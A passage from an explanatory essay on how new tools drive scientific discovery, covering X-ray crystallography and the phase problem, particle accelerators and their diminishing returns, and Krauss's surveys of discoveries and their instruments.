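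William Lawrence Bragg, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, found a simple rule for the directions. He treated the layers of atoms as a stack of weak mirrors. A wave that reflects off the second layer travels further than one that reflects off the first, by 2d × sin(angle), where d is the distance between layers and the angle is the one between the beam and the layers. The two waves reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number, n, of wavelengths. At other angles the reflections from thousands of layers cancel out. Bragg's law is therefore

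n × wavelength = 2d × sin(angle)

In rock salt, one set of layers is 2.82 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). For X-rays of 1.54 Å, a common laboratory wavelength, the first reflection has n = 1, so

sin(angle) = 1.54 / (2 × 2.82) = 0.273, and the angle ≈ 15.8°

Crystallographers usually work backwards, measuring the angle to find d.

The angles of the reflections show how far apart the layers are, and their brightness helps show which atoms the layers contain. Potassium and chlorine scatter X-rays almost equally, so potassium chloride reflects them like a simple grid of identical atoms. Sodium scatters less than chlorine, and Bragg saw a more complex pattern from sodium chloride. In June 1913 he worked out from such comparisons that the two kinds of atom alternate in all three directions. *Golden oldies* quotes his later admission that the evidence was "rather indirect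 and slender", but measurements with his father, William Henry Bragg, confirmed the structure.

X-ray crystallography showed that each atom in rock salt has six neighbours of the other element, so the crystal contains no separate molecules of one sodium and one chlorine atom. This surprised many chemists, and Henry Armstrong was still ridiculing the idea in 1927. Chemical reactions could show the proportions of sodium and chlorine but not the arrangement of the atoms, so crystallography was a domain-opening tool from the start.

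### The phase problem

Salt's structure was easy to solve because its symmetry fixes the position of every atom. In pyrite and calcite, one number is left to find for each crystal. *Facing the phase problem* describes how Bragg found it by comparing the brightness he measured with the brightness predicted from different models. This trial and error soon becomes hopeless as molecules get larger. The protein myoglobin has 1,260 atoms besides hydrogen, each with three coordinates, so there are almost 3,800 numbers to find.

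In principle, a calculation can turn the spots into an image. Each spot corresponds to a set of evenly spaced stripes across the crystal, and adding all the stripes together gives a map of where the electrons are. In one dimension,

electron density at x = sum over all spots of F × cos(2πhx − φ)

Here x is the position within one repeat of the crystal, and h is the number of stripes that fit into that repeat. F is the strength of the stripes, which crystallographers get from the square root of the spot's brightness. The phase, φ, gives the position of the stripes' crests. Detectors record brightness but not phase. *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin* (Perutz, 1962) explains that half the information needed for the image is therefore missing, and the same spots could produce an infinite number of images.

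Dorothy Hodgkin got round the problem for penicillin by using chemical knowledge and comparing related crystals. By 1943 chemists knew which atoms penicillin contained but disagreed about which of two arrangements was right. Hodgkin's team photographed crystals of its sodium, potassium and rubidium salts. The maps seemed to conflict, so she drew two of them to the same scale, laid one over the other and turned them until many peaks lined up. According to the Nobel Prize's *Perspectives*, the result settled the argument in 1945. By then factories were already growing penicillin in bulk from mould, so the structure did little for the wartime supply, but it later helped chemists make modified antibiotics.

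Vitamin B12 is a larger molecule than penicillin, and its structure took Hodgkin's team nearly ten years to solve, with help from three of the first electronic computers, according to IUCr's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1964*. Crystallography had settled penicillin's structure by deciding between two existing proposals, but the B12 structure, which Hodgkin determined in 1956, contained a ring of atoms that chemists had not suspected.

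James Watson and Francis Crick avoided the phase problem for DNA by building models. X-ray photographs by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling showed the cross-shaped pattern of a helix, with a repeat every 34 Å and units stacked 3.4 Å apart, or ten to a turn. Watson and Crick combined these measurements with chemical evidence about how DNA's four bases pair, and published the double-helix structure in April 1953. Linus Pauling, probably the best model-builder of the time, had proposed a three-stranded structure two months earlier, working from poorer X-ray pictures. The better pictures clearly mattered, but they did not by themselves show how the bases pair. Crystallographers could not check a full turn of the helix atom by atom until about 1980.

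### Heavy atoms and the first proteins

Max Perutz began X-ray work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, at Cambridge in 1937. Hodgkin and J. D. Bernal had shown three years earlier that protein crystals give sharp patterns if they stay wet. Perutz therefore had good photographs from the start, but for 16 years he had no reliable way to recover the phases.

The solution was to attach a heavy atom, such as mercury, to every molecule in the crystal without disturbing the rest. J. M. Robertson had already used this method, isomorphous replacement, on small molecules. Petsko, in *The Father of Us All*, writes that nobody except Perutz believed it could work for a protein as large as myoglobin, let alone haemoglobin. Their doubt is understandable, because one mercury atom supplies less than 1% of the electrons in a myoglobin molecule. But the waves from the light atoms mostly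 cancel one another. The strength of a typical spot grows only with the square root of their number, so for myoglobin it is about

√1,260 × 7 electrons per atom ≈ 250

Mercury has 80 electrons, so a single atom can change a typical spot's strength by up to about a third.

Suppose a spot has strength 10 without mercury and 12 with it, and that mercury alone would give 3. Waves add according to

12² = 10² + 3² + 2 × 10 × 3 × cos(difference in phase)

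The cosine is therefore 0.58, and the protein's phase differs from the mercury's by 54° in one direction or the other. A second crystal, with a heavy atom in a different place, usually shows which direction is right. The crystallographer has to locate the heavy atoms before doing this calculation, and then repeat it for every spot.

In 1953 Perutz developed his first photograph of haemoglobin with mercury. He was jubilant to find the spots in exactly the same places as without mercury but slightly different in brightness, according to a later account quoted in The Independent. He produced his first three-dimensional structure in 1959, 22 years after he started.

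John Kendrew, a colleague of Perutz, used the method on the smaller protein myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin lacks the chemical groups that hold mercury in haemoglobin, so his team tried several hundred substances to find two or three that worked. *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (Kendrew, 1962) describes building the image in stages, because halving the size of the smallest visible detail requires eight times as many spots. In 1957, a map from 400 spots showed the path of the protein chain at a resolution of 6 Å. In 1959, a map from nearly 10,000 spots reached 2 Å, enough to place most of the chain's side groups. That stage required about a quarter of a million brightness measurements, because the team needed several crystals and exposures.

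The myoglobin work is also direct evidence that computers helped science. Perutz estimated that the final calculation, at 2 Å resolution, took about five billion additions and subtractions. A clerk doing one every second for 2,000 hours a year would have needed almost 700 years, while the Cambridge computer EDSAC II did the main part of the calculation in about 12 hours. Both scientists considered fast computers essential. In terms of the earlier model, the computer was a complement that let X-rays add protein structures to S, the pool of reachable discoveries.

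No other method could have produced these structures at the time. The first viable alternative was nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses magnetic fields and radio waves to measure distances between atoms in dissolved molecules. It did not produce a full protein structure until the mid-1980s, so without crystallography, biologists would probably have waited another 25 years for one.

### The Protein Data Bank as a measure of pace

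In 1971 crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins, DNA and RNA. It began with seven structures, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*. The later year-end totals below come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, and the latest total comes from wwPDB (2026), the international partnership that runs the archive.

| Date | Entries | Average yearly growth since previous date |
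|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 7 | – |
| 1981 | 85 | 28% |
| 1991 | 694 | 23% |
| 2001 | 16,393 | 37% |
| 2011 | 77,411 | 17% |
| 2021 | 185,401 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 250,441 | 7% |

The number of new entries per year rose from 16 in 1981 to 2,810 in 2001 and 12,586 in 2021. But percentage growth has fallen since the 1990s, and the latest doubling took more than nine years. As with American corn yields, growth looks faster when measured in units than in percentages.

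By 1971 crystallographers had shown that they could solve the structures of several kinds of protein, and the opening phase was largely over. Most of the growth in the table came from faster work. From the 1970s, synchrotrons supplied much stronger X-ray beams, and *Macromolecular Nanocrystal Structural Analysis with Electron and X-Rays* describes how these let researchers use ever smaller crystals. Genetically engineered bacteria produced proteins that had been scarce, so crystallographers no longer depended on sources like the sperm whales that supplied Kendrew's myoglobin. Robots set up crystallisation trials, and electronic detectors replaced film.

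In 1962 Kendrew wrote that a general way of attaching heavy atoms to proteins would do more than anything else to open up the field. From about 1990 researchers could often grow proteins with selenium in place of sulphur and get the phases from a single crystal by tuning the wavelength of a synchrotron beam. They could also use software to get approximate phases from the structure of a similar protein in the archive, so each solved structure made similar ones easier to solve.

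The archive is an unusually good record of pace, but it doesn't show how much each of these improvements contributed, how many people were working or how much money they had. The jump in the early 1990s happened partly because journals began requiring authors to deposit their structures. An entry is not always a new protein, because researchers often solve the same one many times with different drugs or mutations.

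### Entries and new folds

A stricter measure is the number of known folds, the basic ways a protein chain arranges its coils and strands in space. Andreeva, Howorth and colleagues (2007), in *Data growth and its impact on the SCOP database*, found that the number of known structures had grown by a factor of more than 20 since 1994, but the number of folds had grown only by a factor of 4, to 1,086.

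New folds did arrive faster for a time. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* tracked when protein families, which are groups of related proteins, got their first structure. Thirteen families did in 1990, and 75% of those structures had a new fold. By about 2005 more than 300 families a year did, but only 17% of those structures had a new fold. So new folds rose from roughly 10 a year to 55, a five- or sixfold increase, while yearly entries rose more than 30-fold.

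Even the number of protein families whose first structure was solved each year then stopped growing. Mistry, Kloppmann and colleagues (2013), in *An estimated 5% of new protein structures solved today*, found that it averaged 547 from 2004 to 2007 and then settled at about 450. Over 20 years, the number of such families per 100 new structures fell from about 20 to about 5.

Part of this slowdown reflects what researchers chose to study. A medically important enzyme may be worth solving a hundred times, and borrowed phases make familiar proteins easier to solve. Around 2000, large structural genomics programmes began choosing proteins unlike those already in the archive. *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* reports that 16% of the protein units they solved belonged to a new fold or a new group of distantly related families, against 4% for other laboratories. Choice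 made a large difference, but researchers had expected about 40%, which suggests that undiscovered common folds were also running out.

Some folds remained to be found, however. Mistry and colleagues calculated that 56% of known protein families still had no solved structure in 2012, although these were mostly small and together held only 17% of known protein regions. Chandonia, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *SCOPe*, classified structures from 74 large families that their database had missed and found a new fold in 22 of them. Experts still classify the first member of a family by hand, so the official count of folds also lags behind the solved structures.

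Repeated structures are also useful. Drug designers need to see how a known protein holds each new molecule, and the accumulated entries later supplied the training data for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. But anyone who measures new knowledge about protein shapes by the archive's size will overestimate the acceleration several times over.

### Molecules that would not crystallise

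X-ray crystallography needs crystals, and many proteins do not form them. Proteins that sit in cell membranes are often unstable outside the membrane, and large molecular machines may bend too much to pack in a regular pattern. Cryo-electron microscopy works without crystals. Researchers spread purified molecules in a thin film of water and freeze it so quickly that ice crystals cannot form. They then take many thousands of pictures with a weak electron beam, because a strong one would destroy the molecules.

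Each picture is very noisy and shows a molecule from an unknown direction. Software sorts the pictures by direction, averages similar ones and combines the averages into a three-dimensional map. If the noise is random, averaging 10,000 pictures reduces it 100-fold. The microscope's lenses form an image, so the pictures keep the phases that an X-ray detector loses.

Jacques Dubochet's group developed the freezing method in the early 1980s, but the maps it produced were too blurred to show most atomic detail until about 2013, when better electron detectors and software became available. That year a team in San Francisco used them to determine the structure of TRPV1, a membrane protein that responds to heat and to the active ingredient of chilli peppers. Crystallographers had failed to get suitable crystals of the whole protein.

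Other laboratories followed quickly. The archive released 67 electron-microscopy structures in 2012, 2,386 in 2020 and 7,240 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB. X-ray crystallography levelled off, with 9,921 structures in 2016 and 10,084 in 2025, so nearly all the recent growth in yearly entries has come from the newer tool. Researchers would eventually have crystallized some of these molecules, so cryo-electron microscopy has sped up existing work as well as making new structures accessible. Very small proteins give too little contrast for the method, and researchers still have to purify every sample.

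### Nobel Prizes and function

*The Nobel Prize*, a list by the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), contains 35 prizes from 1901 to 2025 that relate to or used crystallographic methods. That is about a tenth of all science prizes, but the definition is generous. *Nobel Laureates through Crystallography*, an earlier count by Spain's national research council (CSIC), lists 29 prizes up to 2013, including those for the discovery of X-rays, the wave nature of electrons and experiments on graphene. A count restricted to diffraction methods and the structures they revealed would give roughly 15. Even that is impressive for one technique, though it doesn't measure the pace of discovery.

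A molecule's structure may be solved long before anyone understands how it works. In his Nobel lecture, Perutz admitted that the structure of haemoglobin carrying oxygen did not explain its behaviour. When one of its four iron atoms binds oxygen, the others bind it more readily, so chemists expected the iron atoms to be close together, but the structure showed them far apart. A second structure, of haemoglobin without oxygen, showed that two of the four chains had moved apart by more than 7 Å, which gave a clue. Perutz needed detailed structures of both forms before he could propose a mechanism in 1970, 11 years after his first structure.

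Watson and Crick saw almost at once from the structure of DNA that each of the paired strands could serve as a template for a new partner, although other scientists still had to test the idea and work out the genetic code. By contrast, the structural genomics programmes often produced structures of proteins whose function was unknown. Andreeva and colleagues describe two families of enzymes with similar structures and chemistry, a resemblance nobody noticed for ten years after crystallographers had solved both.

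## Particle accelerators

X-rays can show how atoms are arranged, but their wavelengths are far too long to reveal anything inside an atomic nucleus. Physicists study nuclei by making particles collide at high speed. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford broke up nitrogen nuclei using particles from radioactive material. These particles were scarce, and their energies reached only about 8 million electronvolts (8 MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when one volt accelerates it. Physicists wanted machines that could supply fast particles instead, but machines that use a single very high voltage tend to spark.

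### How a cyclotron works

In 1929 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought of a way to accelerate particles by using a modest voltage many times. His cyclotron is a flat, round vacuum chamber between the poles of a magnet. In the usual design it contains two hollow, D-shaped electrodes with a gap between their straight sides. A source at the centre releases ions (charged atoms), and the voltage pulls them across the gap. Inside an electrode, only the magnetic field acts on an ion, bending its path into a half-circle back to the gap. By then the voltage has reversed, so the ion speeds up again as it crosses and follows a wider half-circle. This repeats, and the ion spirals outwards until it reaches the edge.

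The voltage can reverse at a constant rate because a faster ion has proportionately further to go:

time per turn = 2π × mass / (charge × magnetic field)

The ion's final energy depends on the strength of the magnet and the widest circle it can hold:

final energy = (charge × magnetic field × radius)² / (2 × mass)

Livingston (1959), in *History of the Cyclotron*, describes building the first working model as Lawrence's student, using a magnet four inches across. The model accelerated hydrogen ions to 13,000 electronvolts with only 160 volts by pushing them about 80 times. A borrowed magnet 2.5 times as strong raised the energy to 80,000 electronvolts, close to the expected 6.25-fold increase, since energy rises with the square of the magnetic field. By early 1932, an 11-inch machine built with a grant of about $1,000 was accelerating protons to 1.2 MeV.

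Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley was slow to produce major discoveries. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton in Cambridge were the first to split nuclei with an accelerator, using a high-voltage machine of only 0.4 MeV. In February 1934 Lawrence's team heard that physicists in Paris had made ordinary elements radioactive using particles from a natural radioactive source. Within half an hour, the team detected the same effect with their cyclotron. They had missed it before because their counter was wired to the same switch as the beam, so it stopped counting when the bombardment stopped. According to Preuss, in *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril*, some critics still said that nobody had done anything very significant with a cyclotron until Berkeley physicists discovered radioactive hydrogen in 1939. Radioactive carbon-14 followed in 1940.

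Relativity limited a cyclotron's energy, as did its size and magnetic field. As a particle approaches the speed of light, its effective mass increases, so each turn takes longer and it arrives late at the gap. After about 70 to 100 turns, an ion is too far out of step to gain energy, according to *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, a booklet from Lawrence's laboratory. To reach the 100 MeV Lawrence wanted within that many turns would have required about a million volts.

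In the mid-1940s Vladimir Veksler and Edwin McMillan independently found that they could avoid this problem by lowering the frequency of the voltage as the ions gained energy. A synchrotron also strengthens its magnetic field as the particles speed up. This keeps them on one circle, so the machine needs magnets only around a narrow ring. But near the speed of light, energy is proportional to field times radius, so reaching higher energies still takes stronger magnets or a larger ring.

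### Making an antiproton

The Bevatron, a synchrotron that started up at Berkeley in 1954, could accelerate protons to about 6 GeV (6 billion electronvolts). Its designers chose that energy range to make antiprotons, according to Symmetry's *antiproton discovery*. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron had implied that the electron has a positively charged twin, which physicists found in 1932. If the theory also applied to protons, the proton should have a negatively charged twin with the same mass, the antiproton.

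A collision can make an antiproton only together with an extra proton, so two protons go in and four particles come out. A proton's mass, m, is equivalent to 0.938 GeV, so the new pair takes 2m, or about 1.9 GeV. The beam needs far more than this when it hits protons at rest, because momentum cannot disappear. The four particles have to keep moving forwards, and the energy of that motion can't go into making new particles. At the lowest workable energy all four move off together, and relativity gives

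kinetic energy needed = ((4m)² − (2m)²) / (2m) = 6m ≈ 5.6 GeV

A 1 GeV proton hitting a proton at rest leaves only about 0.45 GeV for new particles. Energy from separate collisions cannot be combined, so a 1 GeV machine would not produce an antiproton even if it ran for a thousand years.

Protons inside a nucleus are already moving, and the threshold is lower for one moving towards the beam. *Observation of Antiprotons* (Chamberlain, Segrè and colleagues, 1955) gives a calculated threshold of about 4.3 GeV for this case and mentions a two-step process with a still lower one. But 1 GeV would never be enough, because even with a target heavy enough to absorb all the momentum, the beam would have to supply the 1.9 GeV needed to create the new proton-antiproton pair.

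The team aimed the beam at a copper target and used magnets to select negative particles with a particular momentum. Most of these were mesons, which are lighter than protons and therefore faster at the same momentum. The mesons covered the 40 feet between two detectors in 40 billionths of a second, while a particle with a proton's mass needed 51. Another detector checked the speed a different way. The team found 60 antiprotons in all. They found about one for every 44,000 mesons at a beam energy of 6.2 GeV, and none at the lowest energy they tried, about 4.2 GeV.

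Physicists might also have discovered the antiproton without the Bevatron, by studying cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that can have much higher energies than the Bevatron's protons. They had already recorded several cosmic-ray events that might have been antiprotons, but Chamberlain and colleagues thought none of them conclusive. Someone would probably have found a clear case eventually, but with cosmic rays they could not have produced antiprotons on demand or varied the energy to test when antiprotons began to appear.

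### The Livingston plot

In 1959 Livingston plotted the record energy of each type of accelerator against time on a logarithmic scale. The records formed a nearly straight line, with energy rising tenfold every six years. Ekers describes how each technology improved quickly until it reached a ceiling and a new one replaced it. Together, these technologies raised energies by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years.

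Colliders, which make two beams meet head-on, account for much of the later rise. The momenta of equal beams cancel out, so all the energy is available for the collision. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, calculate that a 7,000 GeV proton hitting one at rest gives a collision energy of about 120 GeV, while two such protons meeting head-on give 14,000. Versions of the Livingston plot often convert a collider's energy into the beam energy that would produce the same collision with a target at rest. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, this is

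14,000² / (2 × 0.938) ≈ 100 million GeV

The conversion squares the collision energy, so this part of the plot looks steeper than the growth in what collisions could produce.

The collision energy of particle colliders rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. The Tevatron near Chicago, which began colliding beams in the mid-1980s, eventually reached 1,960 GeV. The LHC reached 13,000 GeV in 2015, less than seven times as much. At the earlier rate, the increase between the two colliders would have been several hundredfold. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, writes that progress "has slowed down considerably" and that the number of operating colliders fell from nine in the early 1990s to five two decades later.

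Part of the slowdown was deliberate. Some laboratories built lower-energy colliders that produce huge numbers of collisions, to study rare processes precisely. The rate of collisions depends on a machine's luminosity, a measure of how tightly and how often its beams meet. In the earlier model, more energy mainly raises S, the pool of reachable discoveries, and more luminosity mainly raises r, the share found each year. The two overlap, because a higher collision rate can reveal particles too rare to notice before. But luminosity is a poor substitute for energy. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule for proton colliders:

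heaviest discoverable particle ∝ energy^(2/3) × total luminosity^(1/6)

Doubling the energy raises the limit by about 59%. Getting the same gain from luminosity alone would take 16 times as many collisions.

*Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that the logarithm of a collider's energy is a better guide to what it can discover than the energy itself. By that measure, the long exponential rise in energy, tenfold every few years, was a steady advance and did not mean that discovery was accelerating.

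### From the muon neutrino to the Higgs boson

The table lists elementary particles, those with no known smaller parts, that physicists discovered with accelerators from 1962 onwards. It leaves out the up, down and strange quarks, for which the evidence built up gradually.

| Particle | Year | Machine | Highest collision energy, colliders only (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon neutrino | 1962 | Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, Brookhaven | – |
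| Charm quark | 1974 | SPEAR, Stanford, and the Brookhaven machine | 8 (SPEAR) |
| Tau lepton | 1975 | SPEAR | 8 |
| Bottom quark | 1977 | Fermilab's proton synchrotron | – |
| Gluon | 1979 | PETRA, Hamburg | 47 |
| W and Z bosons | 1983 | Super Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 910 |
| Top quark | 1995 | Tevatron, Fermilab | 1,960 |
| Tau neutrino | 2000 | Tevatron beam on a fixed target | – |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | LHC, CERN | 13,600 |

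Four of these ten particles were discovered in the 1970s, and only three since 1990. Most of the later ones had also been predicted before they were found. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, as part of an explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, then waited 48 years for a machine that could make it.

LEP, the previous collider in the LHC's tunnel, came very close to the energy it needed to make Higgs bosons. It collided electrons with their antiparticles, and its main way of making a Higgs boson also produced a Z boson. The two have masses of about 125 and 91 GeV, so this takes about 216 GeV, and LEP reached only 209. Its results still helped the search for the Higgs, as did the Tevatron's, according to UC Santa Barbara's *US Scientists Celebrate Nobel Prize for Higgs Discovery*.

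The discovery of the Higgs boson completed the standard model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Many physicists hoped the LHC would also find particles outside that theory, such as heavier partners of the known ones or the particles that make up dark matter. By the end of 2025 it had found none, but its experiments had discovered more than 70 new composite particles made of quarks. The LHC would therefore look highly productive if all new particles were counted.

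The LHC was also still producing other results. In 2025 the LHCb collaboration reported the first clear difference between the decays of the matter and antimatter versions of a baryon, a type of particle that includes the proton. The same year the CMS and ATLAS collaborations reported signs that a top quark and its antiparticle can briefly bind together. Both results are important, but the standard model allows for them. LHC experiments have also ruled out many proposed particles over wide ranges of mass. These exclusions help theorists decide which ideas to drop, but a count of discoveries doesn't include them.

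### The rising cost of a discovery

New technology has made collision energy far cheaper. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (Zimmermann, 2018) estimates that CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 cost 60 million Swiss francs per GeV and the LHC 0.3 million, both in 2008 prices. But collision energy rose almost 2,000-fold, from about 7 GeV to a planned 14,000, so the price of the whole machine rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.4 billion francs to 4.2 billion. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) puts the LHC at around $10 billion, presumably because that figure includes more of the project.

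These figures allow a rough comparison of cost per discovery. The Brookhaven synchrotron in the table was similar to CERN's and opened at about the same time. Physicists used it to make three discoveries that won Nobel Prizes: the muon neutrino, the charm quark and an unexpected difference between matter and antimatter. If it cost the same as CERN's, each discovery cost about 150 million francs. The LHC's only Nobel-winning discovery so far, the Higgs boson, cost 4.2 billion francs on the same basis, nearly 30 times as much. This comparison leaves out detectors and running costs, treats all four discoveries as equal and ignores anything the LHC has yet to find.

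Cost now limits the field as much as physics does. The United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 40,000 GeV machine, in 1993 after construction had begun. Shiltsev put worldwide spending on particle physics at about $3 billion a year and assumed that no more than a third could go to one new collider, which suggests a ceiling of around $10 billion over a decade.

Cost forecasts can be badly wrong, though. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi extended the Livingston plot to a giant machine that would cost $170 billion and open in 1994, according to *The International Linear Collider* (2007). Fermi assumed the beam would hit a fixed target, but colliding beams later made such a machine unnecessary.

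### Accelerators and the Nobel Prize

Haussecker and Chao (2011), in *Influence of Accelerator Science on Physics Research*, tried to measure how much accelerators had contributed to physics as a whole. They examined every physics Nobel Prize from 1939 to 2009, using 331 documents such as research papers and Nobel lectures. They counted a laureate only if a document the laureate had written explicitly cited accelerator physics or equipment developed after 1928 as contributing directly to the work.

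By this test, accelerators had influenced 39 of 141 laureates and 24 of 85 separate pieces of prize-winning research, or 28% in both cases. From 1943, research they had influenced won a prize every 2.9 years on average. The longest gaps were from 1968 to 1976 and from 1995 to 2004. In a covering letter, Chao attributes the first partly to a slowdown in nuclear physics and the second to one in high-energy physics.

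The 28% is probably a little high, because the researchers did not apply their test consistently. They excluded the theorist Gerard 't Hooft on the grounds that accelerator experiments had confirmed his theory without helping him develop it. But they included Steven Weinberg and four other theorists whose entries mention only later confirmation. Without those five, the share of laureates falls to 24%.

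The count also includes indirect influences, such as an ion-trapping method that grew out of accelerator physics. It does not show what the laureates would have achieved without accelerators, or whether discoveries came faster. Chao, an accelerator physicist, says he began the study partly because he thought his field lacked recognition. Still, even on the stricter count, roughly a quarter of the prizes is a large share for one family of tools.

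### Accelerators as shared laboratories

Electrons emit X-rays and lose energy when magnets bend their path. The energy loss is a problem in a collider, but at synchrotron light sources, researchers use the X-rays to study materials, and crystallographers use them to study proteins. Researchers from many fields apply for a few hours or days of time on these machines.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, tested whether such facilities lead to more original research. They compared 310,086 papers from 88 large facilities with about 3 million other papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research team. The facilities were mostly light sources and neutron sources, along with some other laboratories, but did not include the LHC. The study counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals.

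After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, papers using a facility had an estimated 37.9% chance of being novel, compared with 36.4% for other papers. Facility papers also drew on a slightly wider range of disciplines, scoring 0.141 against 0.138 on an index of interdisciplinarity. With so many papers, neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the relative increases are only about 4% and 2%.

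The gains varied by field. In the health sciences, the chance that a paper was novel was 62.3% with a facility and 57.7% without. In the social sciences it was 43.7% with a facility and 30.1% without, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 26,000 papers. Novelty rose by only 1.3 percentage points in the life sciences, about the same as in the physical sciences. Interdisciplinarity rose by about 9% in the life sciences and 13% in the health sciences, but fell very slightly in the physical sciences.

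Facilities tend to give time to researchers who are already successful, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of their talent to the machine. Comparing papers by the same scientist reduces this problem. When Zhang and colleagues stopped comparing within authors, the estimated effect on novelty rose by about a quarter, which suggests that who uses the facilities affects the results.

The method cannot account for differences between one scientist's projects. A biologist may take their most unusual idea to a synchrotron and do routine work in their own lab, and the committees that allocate time may favour unusual proposals. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their result as a correlation and suggest comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. The measure of novelty is also imperfect, since a biologist who uses a synchrotron will probably cite physics journals even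 if the finding is ordinary. However, facility papers were also somewhat more likely to introduce new words and phrases, so unusual citations probably don't fully explain the result.

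## What surveys of major discoveries show about tools

The telescope and the microscope are famous because they worked, so judging by them may overstate what new tools usually do. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has instead collected more than 750 major discoveries and checked how many depended on a new tool.

### 761 discoveries and their tools

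Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, started with all 533 discoveries that won a science Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, including economics, and added 228 older or unrewarded discoveries from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries. For each of the 761, Krauss used the main publication reporting the discovery to record the methods and instruments behind it.

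Observation played a part in 94% of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81% and experiment in 75%. Only 71% combined all three, as the textbook scientific method requires. Einstein, for example, ran no experiment to find the law of the photoelectric effect. According to Krauss, every discovery used a "sophisticated" method or instrument that extended the researchers' senses or reasoning. Spectrometers, centrifuges and X-ray diffraction each contributed to at least a tenth of the discoveries. Statistical methods, which Krauss groups with mathematics, contributed to 62%.

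In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, Krauss (2026) makes the stronger claim that all these discoveries relied on a new method or tool. The careers website AcademicJobs, summarising Krauss's work, reports that 25% of the Nobel-winning discoveries came from people who built a tool and then used it, and 47% from people who adopted a tool someone else had built. In the other 28%, the tool was itself the discovery.

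The lag between tool and discovery also seems to have shortened. Krauss puts the average at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the 1900s, 10 years in the second half and 6 years most recently.

Another of Krauss's studies, *Predictable serendipity* (2026), found that scientists reported a moment of chance in about one in six major discoveries. Krauss argues that new tools explain these discoveries too, because other people using the same tools could have made them. One example is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 with a discharge tube, which passes an electric current through thin gas. The tube made the discovery possible for many other physicists, but they had been producing X-rays for years without knowing it. Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia had made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890.

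*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields of science to the methods that made them possible. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each opened more than ten fields. Krauss concludes that science opens new fields about as fast as scientists create new tools. However, about a quarter of the fields, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are themselves methods, so by definition they could not have existed before their tools. The remaining fields are better evidence that tools matter, but tracing each field to a tool doesn't show that periods with more new tools also had more new fields.

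### What counts as a new tool

Krauss (2026) argues in *Discovery tools* that the tools behind major discoveries were new. It may be close to trivial that every major discovery depended on some tool, since nearly every experiment uses one. Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool only if the tool was developed recently and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem. A discovery that a chemist made by weighing powder on an ordinary balance would not count.

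This makes the claim less trivial, but it still needs a comparison with ordinary research. If most forgotten papers also relied on recent tools, new tools would not explain why some research led to great discoveries. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) offer a partial comparison in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*. They used software to classify more than 3 million papers from 1980 to 2019 and identify those whose main contribution was a new method. These made up 30% to 50% of papers at every citation level, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%, so inventing a method is common even in papers that hardly anyone cites.

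A broad definition of "method" can also include ideas. In 1965, Roger Penrose proved without any observation or experiment that black holes follow from Einstein's theory of gravity, so the only tool he could have used is mathematics. In *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field’s influential empirical methods*, Krauss counts the game theory of 1950 as a methodological advance, alongside randomised trials. Krauss's definition in *Discovery tools* excludes theoretical frameworks and mental abilities such as forming hypotheses, but many economists would call game theory a theoretical framework. If new mathematics counts as a tool, even a discovery made entirely by thinking supports Krauss's theory, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would contradict it.

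The claim is easier to test for physical instruments, because they are clearly distinct from ideas. There is also some independent evidence that methods in general matter. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, found that over the past 40 years the chemistry prize has gone most often to people who developed new research methods.

An essential tool may still supply only part of a discovery. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, but he thought it was ordinary air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier concluded in 1777 that it was a distinct gas. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler examined the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found that discovering a new kind of thing takes both an observation and an at least partly correct idea of what it is. Researchers will find either tools or ideas in these discoveries, depending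 on which they look for.

### Shorter lags and forgotten failures

The shortening lag between tool and discovery depends heavily on which tool one counts from. Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium more than 200 years after Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope, but only one year after introducing solid cultures.

If researchers date each discovery from its newest tool, the average lag will fall whenever experiments start to use more tools at once. Suppose the tools in use are anywhere from 0 to 60 years old, with every age equally likely. For a discovery that uses n of them,

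average age of the newest tool = 60 / (n + 1)

The answer is 30 years with one tool, 20 with two, 10 with five and 6 with nine. These numbers are only illustrative, but they come close to Krauss's series even though no tool in the example leads to discoveries sooner. A modern laboratory certainly combines more tools than a nineteenth-century one did.

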